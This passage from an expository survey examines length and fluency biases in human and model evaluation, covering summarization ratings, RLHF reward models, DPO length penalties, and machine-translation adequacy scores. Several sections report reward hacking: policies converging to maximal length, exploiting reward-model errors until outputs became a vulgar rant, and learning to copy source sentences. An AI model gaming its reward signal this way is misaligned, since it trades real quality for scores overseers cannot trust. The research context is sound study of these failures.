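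*DecipherPref* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed the published ratings and found the same contrast between Reddit and news. To rank traits such as being fluent or being in the shortest quarter, it counted the winning summary's traits as having beaten the loser's, leaving out any that both shared. Raters clearly favoured long news summaries. On Reddit, the strongest trait was serving the same purpose as the original post, such as asking for advice, and being in the longest quarter by number of characters ranked only eighth.

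### Is one slope enough?

The logistic regression has a single β, so a given length ratio is worth the same for every pair of systems. The news scores give some reason to doubt this, because there Stiennon and colleagues estimated the effect of length separately for each system. (T5 is an existing model trained on news summaries.)

| System | Average length in characters | Average score | Change per 100 extra characters |
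|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit-trained, supervised, 6.7 billion | 127 | 4.41 | 0.38 |
| Reddit-trained, feedback, 1.3 billion | 166 | 4.86 | 1.28 |
| Reddit-trained, feedback, 6.7 billion | 175 | 5.25 | 0.87 |
| References | 314 | 5.54 | 0.14 |
| T5 | 316 | 5.92 | 0.30 |
| Lead-3 | 475 | 6.23 | 0.34 |

An extra 100 characters was associated with a gain nine times as large for the smaller feedback-trained model as for the references. Diminishing returns probably explain some of the difference, since a second sentence usually adds more than a fifth sentence does, but they can't explain all of it, because the supervised model wrote the shortest summaries and still gained only 0.38. Extra text may help more when the system uses it to say something useful.

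The choice of slope can change a conclusion. If the researchers had adjusted lead-3 with the references' slope of 0.14, its expected score at 314 characters would have been 6.00, and its lead over the references would have been 0.46 instead of 0.14. Length would then explain a third of the original lead instead of four fifths.

The same thing happens with the 0.84-point gap between the two 6.7-billion-parameter models on news. Their summaries differed by 48 characters, which explains about a fifth of the gap if we use the supervised model's slope and half of it if we use the feedback-trained model's. The finding that length explained "about a third" of the gap on Reddit rests on many more comparisons and a narrower range of lengths, but it also depends on assuming a common slope.

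The effect of length may also level off more abruptly than a smooth curve such as a logarithm would. In the Reddit ratings that Hu and colleagues analysed, the estimated strengths of the traits imply that a summary in the longest quarter would beat one in the shortest quarter 71% of the time, but would beat one in the second-longest quarter only 51% of the time. By that estimate, raters disliked short summaries more than they liked long ones.

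Another problem is that a relationship between length and score across individual texts may not hold across systems. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) illustrates this, though its judges were six AI models grading answers against a list of criteria. Longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, with a median rank correlation of 0.60 to 0.74 depending on the judge. Yet answers by one group of writers averaged about 230 characters and scored 0.875 on average, while answers by another group averaged about 520 characters and scored 0.868. Longer answers to a question scored higher because they met more of the criteria, but the wordier writers used more words to meet the same criteria. A correction based on the pattern within questions would have lowered the wordier writers' scores even though their extra length hadn't raised them.

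### When lengths hardly overlap

Even a slope that fits a system well may not hold at lengths the system never produces. The 6.7-billion-parameter feedback-trained model wrote news summaries of 175 characters on average, with a standard deviation of 30. At its own slope, it would score about 6.5 at T5's average length of 316 characters, compared with T5's 5.92. But 316 characters is almost five standard deviations above the model's average, so it probably wrote no summaries of that length that could test the prediction.

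Such a prediction is unreliable, as the smaller feedback-trained model shows. The same calculation would give it a score of 6.8 at 316 characters, above the larger model, although it actually scored lower. At lead-3's length of 475 characters, it would score 8.8 on a scale with a maximum of 7.

Stiennon and colleagues did not go that far. They concluded only that their models would probably have scored better on news with longer summaries.

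*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) states the general requirement that each system must produce some short texts and some long ones. Statisticians call this positivity. If a system always writes more than its rival, nobody can accurately estimate how good its texts would be at the rival's length. A regression will still return an estimate, but readers can't tell from the estimate alone that it is a guess.

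The lead-3 calculation is safer in this respect because the references' average of 314 characters is only about 1.4 standard deviations below lead-3's average, so some lead-3 summaries were that short. On Reddit, the token window made the summary lengths overlap from the start.

Another solution is to make the systems write at similar lengths to begin with. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* describes its regression as imperfect and suggests adding a term to the training objective that keeps all models' summaries to a similar length. Sentence compression researchers had likewise recommended rerunning one system to match the length of the other's output.

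### Content that goes out with the padding

The hardest assumption to defend is that a preference for longer text has nothing to do with quality. Because the regression uses only the number of characters or tokens, it subtracts as much for a sentence that supplies the point of the story as for an equally long one that repeats the sentence before it.

One Reddit post shows why it is hard to separate the effect of length from that of quality. An 18-year-old describes three dates with a girl and asks whether he has to say outright that they are a couple. The supervised model's summary is little more than the post's title, which gives the two ages and says that he doesn't know how to read the relationship. It scored 2 out of 7 both for coverage and overall. The summary by the feedback-trained model of the same size is more than twice as long, includes the three dates, his doubts and his question,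 and scored 7 on everything. The supervised summary is short because it leaves out the story, so a regression that includes many such pairs will attribute some of the difference in scores to length.

This may be why the correction in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* was so large. The model trained on human feedback wrote only about 22% more than the supervised one, yet correcting for length lowered the preference for it by 12 points. If length alone explained this, 22% more text would raise a win rate from 50% to about 63%. When Stiennon and colleagues examined pairs of Reddit summaries written by the same model, the longer one won only 54 to 57% of the time. The comparison is rough because the length gap varied across pairs, but some of the 12 points probably came from the content of the longer summaries.

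Other findings also suggest that length and content are hard to separate:

- On the seven-point ratings of Reddit summaries, the feedback-trained models' biggest improvement over the supervised ones was in coverage, which is difficult to improve without adding words.
- Hu and colleagues found that the shortest summaries also tended to be the ones that covered least of the source.
- *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) found that the measured amount of information in chatbots' answers rose with their length.

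The regression attributes 0.55 of lead-3's 0.69-point lead over the references to length. But the researchers also calculated that excluding the 20 cases in which the references did worst would raise the references' relative score by about 0.5. Most of those references had left out a key point. The two explanations add up to more than the whole lead, so they must overlap. Excluding only the worst cases exaggerates their effect, since the references won by a similar margin in 7 others. Still, part of the effect the regression attributes to length probably came from references leaving out key points.

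Whether this is a flaw depends on what the evaluator wants to know. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) applies a similar regression to chatbots and explicitly treats length's influence on the judge as undesirable. That is reasonable if developers are padding their answers to win. If a system's answers are longer because they include what others left out, its length-controlled score is too low, and the true figure lies somewhere between the controlled and raw scores. For the 6.7-billion-parameter model on Reddit, that range is narrow, about 65% to 70%, and the model beats the references at both ends.

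It is hard to separate length from quality by experiment, because changing the length of a text tends to change its quality too. *JudgmentBench* (2026) began with texts that a model had written to different levels of quality. The better text was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs. The researchers then had the weaker texts rewritten until they were longer than the best ones, and asked 12 people to judge again. They concluded that even this could not isolate length bias, because the rewriting might have added useful analysis or changed the texts' quality in other ways.

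### A budget for every summary

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) had raters adjust for length themselves. The project, also from OpenAI, employed many of the same raters and aimed to summarize entire novels without anyone having to read them. A model summarized passages of about 600 tokens, then summarized groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book. At each step, raters compared summaries with the text the model had been given.

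The researchers knew from the Reddit project that if raters preferred longer summaries, a model would learn to write as much as it was allowed to. They therefore asked raters how good each summary was *for its length*. To compare a 100-token summary with a 200-token one, raters were to imagine that those lengths were the limits the writers had been given, and to say which writer had used the space better.

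Wu and colleagues also limited summaries to 128 tokens for a passage, 192 at the next level and 384 above that, and cut off anything beyond the limit before raters saw it. They found that length had an insignificant effect on judged quality under these rules, and decided that they didn't need a statistical correction.

Unlike a regression, this method lets raters read the extra words and judge what they add. Raters can give a longer summary credit for important information, such as the murderer's identity, and penalize it for trivial details, such as descriptions of furniture. The guidelines supported this by defining good coverage to mean that a summary leaves out nothing more important than what it includes and avoids gratuitous small details, which raters should penalize. The method also does not require the summaries to overlap in length or assume what an extra word is worth.

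Judging summaries relative to their length is hard for raters. They have to imagine how good a 100-token summary of the passage could be, and a 200-token one, and then judge how far each real summary falls short. Raters may well do this differently.

It is also unclear how much of the result was due to the instruction. The guidelines, the limits and the examples from which the model first learned may all have helped. The people who wrote those examples had length targets ranging from about half the limit up to the limit, so that the model would try out different lengths. The trained models didn't often reach their limits, whereas the Reddit models had drifted towards the top of their range. This is encouraging, but the limits for books may also have been more generous relative to the material.

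The instruction also changes what raters judge. They can rate a short summary that uses its length well above a longer one that wastes a few words, even if a reader would learn more from the longer one. The ratings then measure how efficiently a system writes but not how much it should write, so someone has to choose the length separately. Wu and colleagues aimed to make each text five to ten times shorter at every step. The instruction works only if raters receive it before they start, whereas a regression can be run on votes already cast.

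## What happened when models were trained on raters' preferences

Biased ratings produce a wrong ranking of systems, and if developers also train a model on those ratings, the bias changes what the model writes. A slight preference among raters can then become a strong tendency in the model's output. OpenAI encountered this problem with copying, rather than length, a year before the Reddit project.

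### Raters who rewarded copying

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of the language model GPT-2 to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. Raters picked the best of four summaries of each text, and the team trained a reward model and then a policy on about 60,000 of these judgments. The models copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news, although nothing in their design favoured copying. Raters preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles.

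Raters had some reason to prefer copied sentences. The researchers instructed them to penalize inaccuracy and redundancy but didn't mention copying, and a copied sentence is usually true. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, 26 of the copying model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate. A model trained to imitate human summaries produced 8 and 19 accurate ones, because it often swapped names or ran separate sentences together.

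But accuracy doesn't explain why raters so rarely chose human-written summaries. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that raters mainly looked for sentences copied from the article, because these were quick to check and let them get through more work. On the Reddit data, raters agreed with the researchers only 46% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time. Guessing would give 25%. The team collected ratings while the model trained, which made quality control harder, and they didn't catch the problem.

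Length could hardly matter here, since every summary that raters saw was 55 to 75 tokens long. It could matter more in the next project.

### How a slight preference grows

Stiennon and colleagues trained their reward model to give each summary *y* of a post *x* a score $r(x,y)$, such that the difference between two scores predicts the raters' choice:

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

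The policy then wrote summaries, received scores for them, and gradually became more likely to write the kind that scored well. To keep it from drifting too far, the researchers subtracted a penalty for departing from the supervised model it had started as:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy writes *y*, $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model would have written it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximizes this reward on average has a known form:

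$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

Suppose two summaries are equally good and a model is equally likely to write either one before training, but raters pick the longer one 55% of the time. The odds are 55 to 45, or 1.22 to 1, so an accurate reward model scores the longer summary higher by ln 1.22 = 0.20. Stiennon and colleagues set λ to 0.05. With that setting, the ideal policy would write the longer summary $e^{0.20/0.05} = e^4$, or about 55, times as often as the shorter one.

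Although real training stops short of this ideal and real summaries differ in more than length, the example shows that a policy can learn to favor length even if the reward model doesn't exaggerate raters' preference for it. When a rater compares two summaries, other differences easily outweigh a slight preference for length. But the policy can gain the small bonus for length on every summary, so its summaries will keep getting longer until they reach a length limit, or until the penalty or a loss of quality outweighs the bonus.

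### What the reward model had learned about length

In practice, the reward models did exaggerate. Stiennon and colleagues had raters improve existing summaries with small edits. Other raters then chose between the original and edited versions without knowing which was which, and the researchers compared their choices with the reward models' scores.

| Effect of the edit | Raters chose the edited version | 1.3-billion-parameter reward model | 6.7-billion-parameter reward model |
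|---|---|---|---|
| Made the summary shorter | 76.2% | 63.6% | 66.0% |
| Made the summary longer | 88.6% | 86.8% | 89.2% |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. For the shortening edits, its main text gives 76.4% for raters and 62.6% for the larger reward model.

Raters were themselves 12 percentage points less likely to choose an improvement that shortened the summary than one that lengthened it. That may be bias, or it may be easier to improve a summary by adding something. The gap was 23 points for the larger reward model, which nearly matched the raters on edits that added text but missed many improvements they recognized in edits that removed text.

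Repetition could also earn a higher score. Given a post's title and the same title pasted twice, the larger reward model scored the doubled version higher 42% of the time. The smaller one did so 15% of the time, so using a bigger reward model did not fix the problem.

The reward model exaggerated raters' preference for longer summaries less on ordinary pairs. When the feedback-trained 6.7-billion-parameter model had written both summaries, the reward model of the same size scored the longer one higher 59.8% of the time, only 4 percentage points more often than raters chose it. The raters' preference therefore probably grew into the model's habit of writing long summaries mostly while the policy was training.

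OpenAI wrote in its announcement of the results that the models "converged to the longest allowable length", so their outputs stopped growing only when they reached the limit.

Weakening the penalty for drift let the policy exploit other errors in the reward model. Summaries improved at first as the researchers optimized harder, then got worse, until higher reward-model scores went with lower human preference. In one post, a 28-year-old asked if it was too late to take up gymnastics. A heavily optimized policy's summary was a long, misspelled rant about stubbornly postponing a hobby, ending with a vulgar demand to change "this policy".

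The regression that controlled for length could do nothing about any of this. It corrected the figure that the researchers reported, after the model had already learned from uncorrected votes. Correcting an evaluation for length does not correct the training signal. (The book-summarization project did change the signal, because its raters had already allowed for length in their votes.)

### How much of the gain was length

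Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured the effect in three other datasets, each containing questions or requests with pairs of answers. In WebGPT, people chose the better answer. In Stack, the preferred answer to a technical question was the one with more upvotes. In RLCD, a model was told to write one good answer and one bad one.

The researchers grouped answers by length, in 20-token ranges, and compared scores before and after training within each group. An improvement within a group can't come from writing more, so it measures the part of the gain that isn't due to length.

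| Dataset | Longer answer was the preferred one | Correlation between score and length | Average tokens before and after training | Share of gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 | 27% |

The 2% for WebGPT is the least reliable of these figures, because answers from before and after training hardly overlapped in length. A stronger penalty for drift kept the answers to about 120 tokens and raised the share to 15%, which is still small. On Stack, answers were already close to the length limit, so there was less to gain from making them longer.

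Raters' preference for longer answers was weakest in the WebGPT data, but reward models trained on that data showed the strongest correlation between length and score. Singhal and colleagues traced this to how the models learned. The models had low confidence on most pairs, and the pairs they predicted confidently were largely those where the longer answer had won. Most of their confident errors were pairs where they scored the longer answer higher but people had chosen the shorter one. If most of what makes an answer good is hard to learn from the data, an easy cue like length strongly influences the score.

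The researchers also trained policies without a reward model, rewarding them only for getting close to a target length. AI judges preferred these policies' answers to the starting model's 56%, 59% and 64% of the time on the three datasets, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% after ordinary training. Any preference for length among the judges can't fully explain this. When the researchers took the longest of eight answers from the starting model, it won only 48%, 57% and 52% of the time, even though on WebGPT and RLCD these answers were longer than the trained policies' answers. Training for length must have changed the writing in other ways. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the starting model discouraged repetition, so the policy had to fill the space with more description.

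Fixes had mixed results. The most direct was to balance the training data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones:

- On Stack this worked well. Answers shrank to 148 tokens, shorter than before training, and the judges preferred them to the ordinary policy's answers 57% of the time.
- On WebGPT it removed the correlation with length, but the reward model then predicted human choices only 52.6% of the time, barely better than a coin toss.
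- On RLCD the correlation hardly moved, from 0.67 to 0.62.

Subtracting a length penalty from the score prevented the policy from improving on WebGPT and Stack. No fix worked on all three datasets.

### The Reddit data without a reward model

Removing the reward model does not necessarily prevent the problem. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which trains the policy directly on the comparisons. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) applied DPO to the Reddit comparisons in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. The summaries that raters preferred averaged 37.9 tokens, and the rejected ones averaged 35.2. The trained model's summaries were about twice as long as either, well outside the range of its training data.

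DPO has no separate reward model, but it has an implicit one. The formula for the ideal policy can be turned around to express the score in terms of the policy, so fitting the policy to raters' choices also fits a score. Park and colleagues used this to build in a cost of *c* per token. The policy now maximizes $r(x,y) - c\,|y|$, where $|y|$ is the summary's length, minus the usual penalty for drift. Solving for the score gives

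$$r(x,y) = \lambda \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + c\,|y| + \text{a term that depends only on the post}$$

The last term is the same for both summaries and cancels when we compare them, which leaves

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \sigma\left(\lambda \log\frac{\pi(A \mid x)}{\pi_0(A \mid x)} - \lambda \log\frac{\pi(B \mid x)}{\pi_0(B \mid x)} + c\,\big(|A| - |B|\big)\right)$$

This closely resembles the regression that Stiennon and colleagues used for evaluation. Both model a rater's choice as a length term plus everything else. If *c* is 0.05 and A is 10 tokens longer, the length term is 0.5, which by itself predicts that A wins 62% of the time. If A does win, training moves the policy toward A less than it would without the length term. If the shorter summary wins, length can't explain the result, so training changes the policy more. The developer has to choose *c*, whereas the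 slope in the regression is estimated from the ratings.

The penalty reduced lengths to slightly above those of the supervised model. On Reddit, it slightly lowered how often GPT-4, acting as the judge, preferred the summaries, but the drop was not statistically significant. Park and colleagues also compared the penalty with the cruder method of keeping summaries short by raising λ. At the same average length, the models with the penalty had a win rate nearly 15% higher. GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, so it is unlikely to have overrated the shorter summaries.

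### Whether the corrections hold

Developers have since proposed many other corrections. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) modifies DPO and reports better performance with outputs 10–40% shorter. ODIN, reviewed in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025), trains separate scores for quality and length and discards the length score before training the policy. These methods reduce the reliance on length but don't eliminate it. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), the best of the corrected reward models still had a correlation of 0.468 between score and length, though some of that correlation may be legitimate.

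Correcting a bias towards long answers can also go too far and create a bias against them. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, where a longer answer can be just as correct. They compared wrong answers of about 184 words with correct answers of about 171 and 477 words. An older reward model favoured the long correct version. Several newer ones, whose developers had selected training data to remove a preference for verbosity, more often scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

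Fein and colleagues reduced both errors by removing the direction in a reward model's internal activations that separates long answers from short ones. They tested this by using the reward model to pick the best of 64 answers, which is a milder test than training a policy.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a modern reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers, fell from 0.56 to 0.41, though its accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change. Training without the penalty caused none of this damage.

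This probably happened because hedging takes words. A model trained to be brief can drop "I'm not certain, but", and reward models tend to score confident answers higher anyway. The result comes from one small model and one reward model, so the loss could be smaller or larger with others, but anyone checking only length would have judged this training run a success.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove more generally that a score computed on a fixed set of texts can be the same whether a correction removed the bias, moved it to another trait or made the trained model worse, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every text. Telling these outcomes apart requires examining what the trained model writes. Of the 30 published works on such corrections that they surveyed, 12 did this. Those 12 found better quality and no sign of a decline in any setting, but they didn't track enough other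 traits to rule out that one bias had replaced another. None of the 30 measured the trained model's confidence.

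## Why fluency and adequacy scores run together

Evaluators can correct a rating for length because a computer can count words, but fluency has no equivalent count. Translation researchers therefore asked raters to score fluency separately, so that a smooth translation with the wrong meaning would score high for fluency and low for adequacy. But the two scores mostly rose and fell together, and by 2017 the field's main competition relied on adequacy alone.

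### The two scales

According to NIST (2005), the paired scores date from evaluations that DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran in the early 1990s. The Linguistic Data Consortium, which produces language data for researchers, later developed the five-point scales that became standard. *Linguistic Resources in Support of Various Evaluation Metrics* (Cieri, Strassel and colleagues, 2007) gives the wording that the consortium's raters saw. Raters scored fluency first, then judged how much of the reference's meaning the translation also expressed.

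| Score | Fluency | Adequacy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Flawless English | All |
| 4 | Good English | Most |
| 3 | Non-native English | Much |
| 2 | Disfluent English | Little |
| 1 | Incomprehensible | None |

The raters were typically college students with limited training for the task. They spent about one minute judging the fluency of each segment, usually a sentence, and two minutes judging its adequacy.

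The scales aren't fully independent even as defined. A rater who has just called a translation incomprehensible can hardly say that it expresses most of the meaning. The adequacy question also covers only what the translation kept, so a translation could add an invented claim and still receive a 5.

Raters had no rules for choosing between levels. In *Choosing the Right Evaluation for Machine Translation*, Denkowski and Lavie give the example of a long sentence in which the system gets one negation wrong. A rater could equally defend scoring it as expressing "most" of the meaning, because only one word is wrong, or "none", because the translation means the opposite of the reference.

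Some errors count against both fluency and adequacy. In *Evaluating Evaluation*, Koehn (2007) asks his audience to score five translations of a French sentence about two countries that serve as a laboratory the EU needs for its internal workings. One reads "The two countries are rather a laboratory for the internal workings of the EU". The English is fine, but it omits the idea that the EU *needs* the laboratory, so it should lose points only for adequacy. Another has "a necessary laboratory the internal operation of the EU". Leaving out "for" makes the phrase ungrammatical and also removes the link between the laboratory and the EU's workings, so a rater could reasonably deduct points on both scales.

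### What the 2007 workshop found

More than 100 people judged translations for the 2007 workshop, 75 of them for at least an hour. Together they spent 330 hours and made over 81,000 judgments, including about 17,800 on each of the two scales. Callison-Burch and colleagues then ranked the systems by average adequacy and by average fluency, and compared the two orders using Spearman's rank correlation:

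$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here *n* is the number of systems and *d* is the difference between a system's two ranks. ρ is 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For German–English news, the five systems ranked the same on both scales except that the second and third swapped places. Those two each moved by one rank, so the squared differences sum to 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.90.

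| Translation direction | News commentary | European Parliament speeches |
|---|---|---|
| German to English | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Spanish to English | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| French to English | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| English to German | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| English to Spanish | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| English to French | 0.95 | 0.96 |

Callison-Burch and colleagues concluded that people have a hard time separating the two aspects, and that the distinction between them "might be false".

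These correlations are limited evidence for that conclusion. Each is calculated from system averages, so it can't show whether a rater who gave a sentence 4 for fluency also tended to give it 4 for adequacy. Each also covers only five to eight systems, so a single bad one can raise the correlation considerably. Saarland University's system was entered in ten of these tests and came last on both scales in nine of them. Leaving it out of the English–German parliamentary test lowers the correlation from 0.71 to 0.50.

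The agreement figures are better evidence that raters struggled with the scales. Two raters gave the same translation the same fluency score 40% of the time and the same adequacy score 38% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Kappa, the measure of agreement, is the share of the possible improvement over chance that raters achieved, which for fluency is

$$\frac{0.40 - 0.20}{1 - 0.20} = 0.25$$

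Koehn's rule of thumb is that "we should start to worry" below 0.4. Raters who saw the same translation twice repeated their own fluency score 63% of the time and their adequacy score 57% of the time.

This kappa is a strict test because it treats a 4 against a 5 as being as much of a disagreement as a 1 against a 5. But when the researchers checked only whether raters agreed on which of two translations deserved the higher score, kappa still rose only to 0.28 for fluency and 0.31 for adequacy. Raters who don't share an idea of what separates a 3 from a 4 may well fall back on how good the translation seems overall.

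### Three explanations for the correlation

Fluency and adequacy scores might correlate simply because translation systems that produce better grammar also convey meaning more accurately. In that case, the scores would rise together even if raters kept the two scales perfectly separate.

Another possible explanation is that bad grammar hides the meaning. Denkowski and Lavie say that raters struggle to get any meaning from a very disfluent translation, so they give it a low adequacy score. They add that a translation has to be fluent, or nearly so, to convey the *full* meaning, since small changes in word order or word endings can alter a sentence's meaning. If this explanation is right, disfluency lowers adequacy, but raters don't give fluent translations higher adequacy scores than they deserve.

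The third possibility is that raters form a general impression of a translation and let it influence both scores. A fluent translation with the wrong meaning would then get too high an adequacy score, which makes this the dangerous possibility for anyone relying on the ratings.

A researcher could tell these apart by editing good translations so that each contains only one kind of error, and by having different people score fluency and adequacy.

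| Explanation | Right meaning, broken grammar | Wrong meaning, good grammar | Different raters for each scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak systems make both kinds of error | Adequacy stays high | Adequacy is low | Correlation remains |
| Bad grammar hides meaning | Adequacy falls | Adequacy is low | Correlation remains |
| A general impression colours both scores | Adequacy falls | Adequacy is too high | Correlation weakens |

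Fluent mistranslations are the most useful test, because raters should overrate their meaning only if a general impression shapes both scores. The 2007 data can't settle whether this happens, since nobody controlled which errors the translations contained. Callison-Burch and colleagues released the individual judgments, so one could check whether fluency and adequacy scores also rise and fall together within a single system's output. That would remove differences between systems but not between sentences, and a difficult sentence can cause both kinds of error.

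The workshop's procedure probably gave raters' general impressions more influence on their scores. Raters at the workshop saw everything at once and spent 26 seconds on the two scores, while the Linguistic Data Consortium's raters finished scoring fluency before they saw a reference and spent about three minutes on both.

### Ranking did not separate them either

Callison-Burch and colleagues recommended replacing the fluency and adequacy scales with ranking, which was faster and produced better agreement. The Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation made ranking the default in 2008. Raters no longer had to score fluency and adequacy separately, but they still had to decide how much each mattered when ranking translations.

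In the 2007 tables, raters' rankings of whole sentences put the systems in an order closer to the fluency order than to the adequacy order in nine of the twelve tests, with one tie. On average, the rankings had a correlation of 0.83 with fluency and 0.79 with adequacy. The difference is small and each test had few systems, so this is only weak evidence that raters favored fluency, but the tables show no sign that they put meaning first when they could choose.

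Ranking had other problems. Denkowski and Lavie describe three translations that differ in one word. The first mistranslates it, the second omits it and the third leaves it in the foreign language. Judges couldn't rank these consistently, and calling them a tie gives developers no information. When two raters give different scores, the evaluator can average them, but opposite rankings cancel out. Agreement declined as more systems of similar quality entered, from a kappa of 0.37 in 2008 to 0.32 in 2009, and as low as 0.26 in 2013. In *Is Machine Translation Getting Better over Time?*, Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2014) add that relative judgments make it difficult to track improvement from year to year.

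### Direct assessment and the z-score

Direct assessment returned to absolute scores but replaced the five levels with a 100-point slider. In *Is all that Glitters in Machine Translation Quality Estimation really Gold?* (2016), Graham, Baldwin and colleagues used a version that showed crowd workers a reference in gray and a translation in black, and asked how far they agreed that the black text "adequately expresses the meaning of the text in gray".

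To catch careless workers, the researchers hid pairs of translations among the tasks, each consisting of a system's output and a deliberately damaged copy. They discarded the ratings of anyone who didn't reliably score the damaged copy lower. For German–English, this left only 2,300 of 7,100 ratings. They then averaged at least 15 ratings for each translation, so no single rater had much effect on its score.

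Before averaging, they standardized the scores. If a rater's scores have a mean of *m* and a standard deviation of *s*, a raw score of *x* becomes

$$z = \frac{x - m}{s}$$

Suppose Ana, a harsh rater whose scores have a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10, gives a translation 55. Ben, whose scores have a mean of 75 and a standard deviation of 20, gives it 85.

- Ana's z-score is (55 − 40)/10 = 1.5.
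- Ben's z-score is (85 − 75)/20 = 0.5.

Ben's raw score is 30 points higher, but Ana liked the translation more by her own standards. The translation's score is the average of their two standardized scores, 1.0.

Standardizing scores removes differences between raters but not a bias they share. Suppose a rater whose scores have a standard deviation of 10 points gives a fluent translation 10 points more for adequacy than an equally faithful but clumsy one. After standardizing, the fluent translation is still one standard deviation ahead. Averaging over more raters doesn't remove the bias either, because it only gives a more precise estimate of a score that includes it.

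### Why fluency was dropped

Direct assessment can measure fluency too. Graham and colleagues discuss an earlier proposal to have raters judge fluency without seeing a reference, so at least that part of the evaluation couldn't favour translations that happened to resemble it. But they left fluency out of their 2016 study because including it would have meant testing about half as many translations.

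The 2016 translation conference (WMT) tried direct assessment alongside ranking, with fluency as an optional tie-breaker. Graham (2016), in *Direct Assessment*, reported that the two methods correlated highly and estimated that direct assessment would take at most half the rating time, about 2.5 hours per system instead of 8. WMT (2017) announced direct assessment as the official human evaluation, and raters that year scored only adequacy.

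That makes sense if an adequacy score measures only adequacy. An experiment on readers' trust in mistranslations later prompted the objection that the score may instead measure overall quality. A rater who understands a clumsy sentence but dislikes the English has only one slider to record that dislike. The wording arguably encourages them to lower the score, since a sentence that takes three readings to understand doesn't express its meaning very *adequately*.

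The high correlation with ranking, which was a reason to adopt direct assessment, fits this objection rather well. Raters doing the ranking had judged whole translations, with nothing in their instructions about meaning. If a score for meaning puts the systems in almost the same order, perhaps it isn't only a score for meaning. But we would see the same correlation if the better systems really were better at both, so it doesn't settle the matter. Without a separate fluency score there is little to check it against. (When raters mark individual errors, as they later did, it is at least possible to see what they deducted points for.)

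### Content scores that included the writing

Summarization comes closer to testing the objection. In *Mind the Gap*, Conroy and Dang (2008) analysed the Document Understanding Conferences from 2005 to 2007. Systems had to answer a question in at most 250 words, using 25 to 50 news articles. NIST's assessors scored each summary from 1 to 5 on five aspects of its writing, then scored its content responsiveness, meaning how much useful information it contained. Bad writing was supposed to affect this score only if it made the information harder to understand.

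In 2006, assessors also gave an overall score, a "gut" reaction meant to combine content and readability. NIST had no time to collect it in 2007. The table shows how the systems' average writing scores correlated with their average content and overall scores.

| Aspect of writing | Content, 2005 | Content, 2006 | Overall, 2006 | Content, 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | −0.05 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
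| Lack of repetition | 0.15 | −0.38 | −0.23 | −0.43 |
| Clear references | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Focus | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Structure and coherence | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The negative figures are largely due to several poor systems whose output had little repetition. Apart from repetition, the 2007 content scores look much more like the 2006 overall scores than the 2006 content scores. Conroy and Dang suspect that the assessors, many of whom had worked on the 2006 evaluation, inadvertently gave more weight to the writing when they had only one score to give.

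The 2005 column is a problem for this explanation. Assessors gave only a content score that year too, but it did not correlate significantly with any aspect of the writing. The comparison can't rule out that giving overall scores in 2006 changed how assessors thought about the task, or that by 2007 the systems that found the best content also wrote better.

The 2005 scores also show that a wide range of quality can easily produce a correlation. Content correlated with structure and coherence at 0.08 among the systems and 0.31 among the ten human summarizers, and neither correlation was significant. With the two groups combined, the correlation was 0.91, mainly because the humans scored higher on everything. The translation workshop's correlations could have arisen in much the same way, from combining good and bad systems.

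Conroy and Dang also compared the 17 systems in 2007 that ended their summaries mid-sentence with the 15 that finished the sentence. The systems that finished scored significantly higher for content (2.79 against 2.46), but not on a ROUGE measure of word overlap (0.098 against 0.092). A clipped last sentence loses a few words of content, but probably not enough to lower the content score by a third of a point. Developers who took care over the last sentence may also have built better systems in other ways that ROUGE didn't detect, so the flaw may not explain the whole difference.

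### Non-experts and the most readable summary

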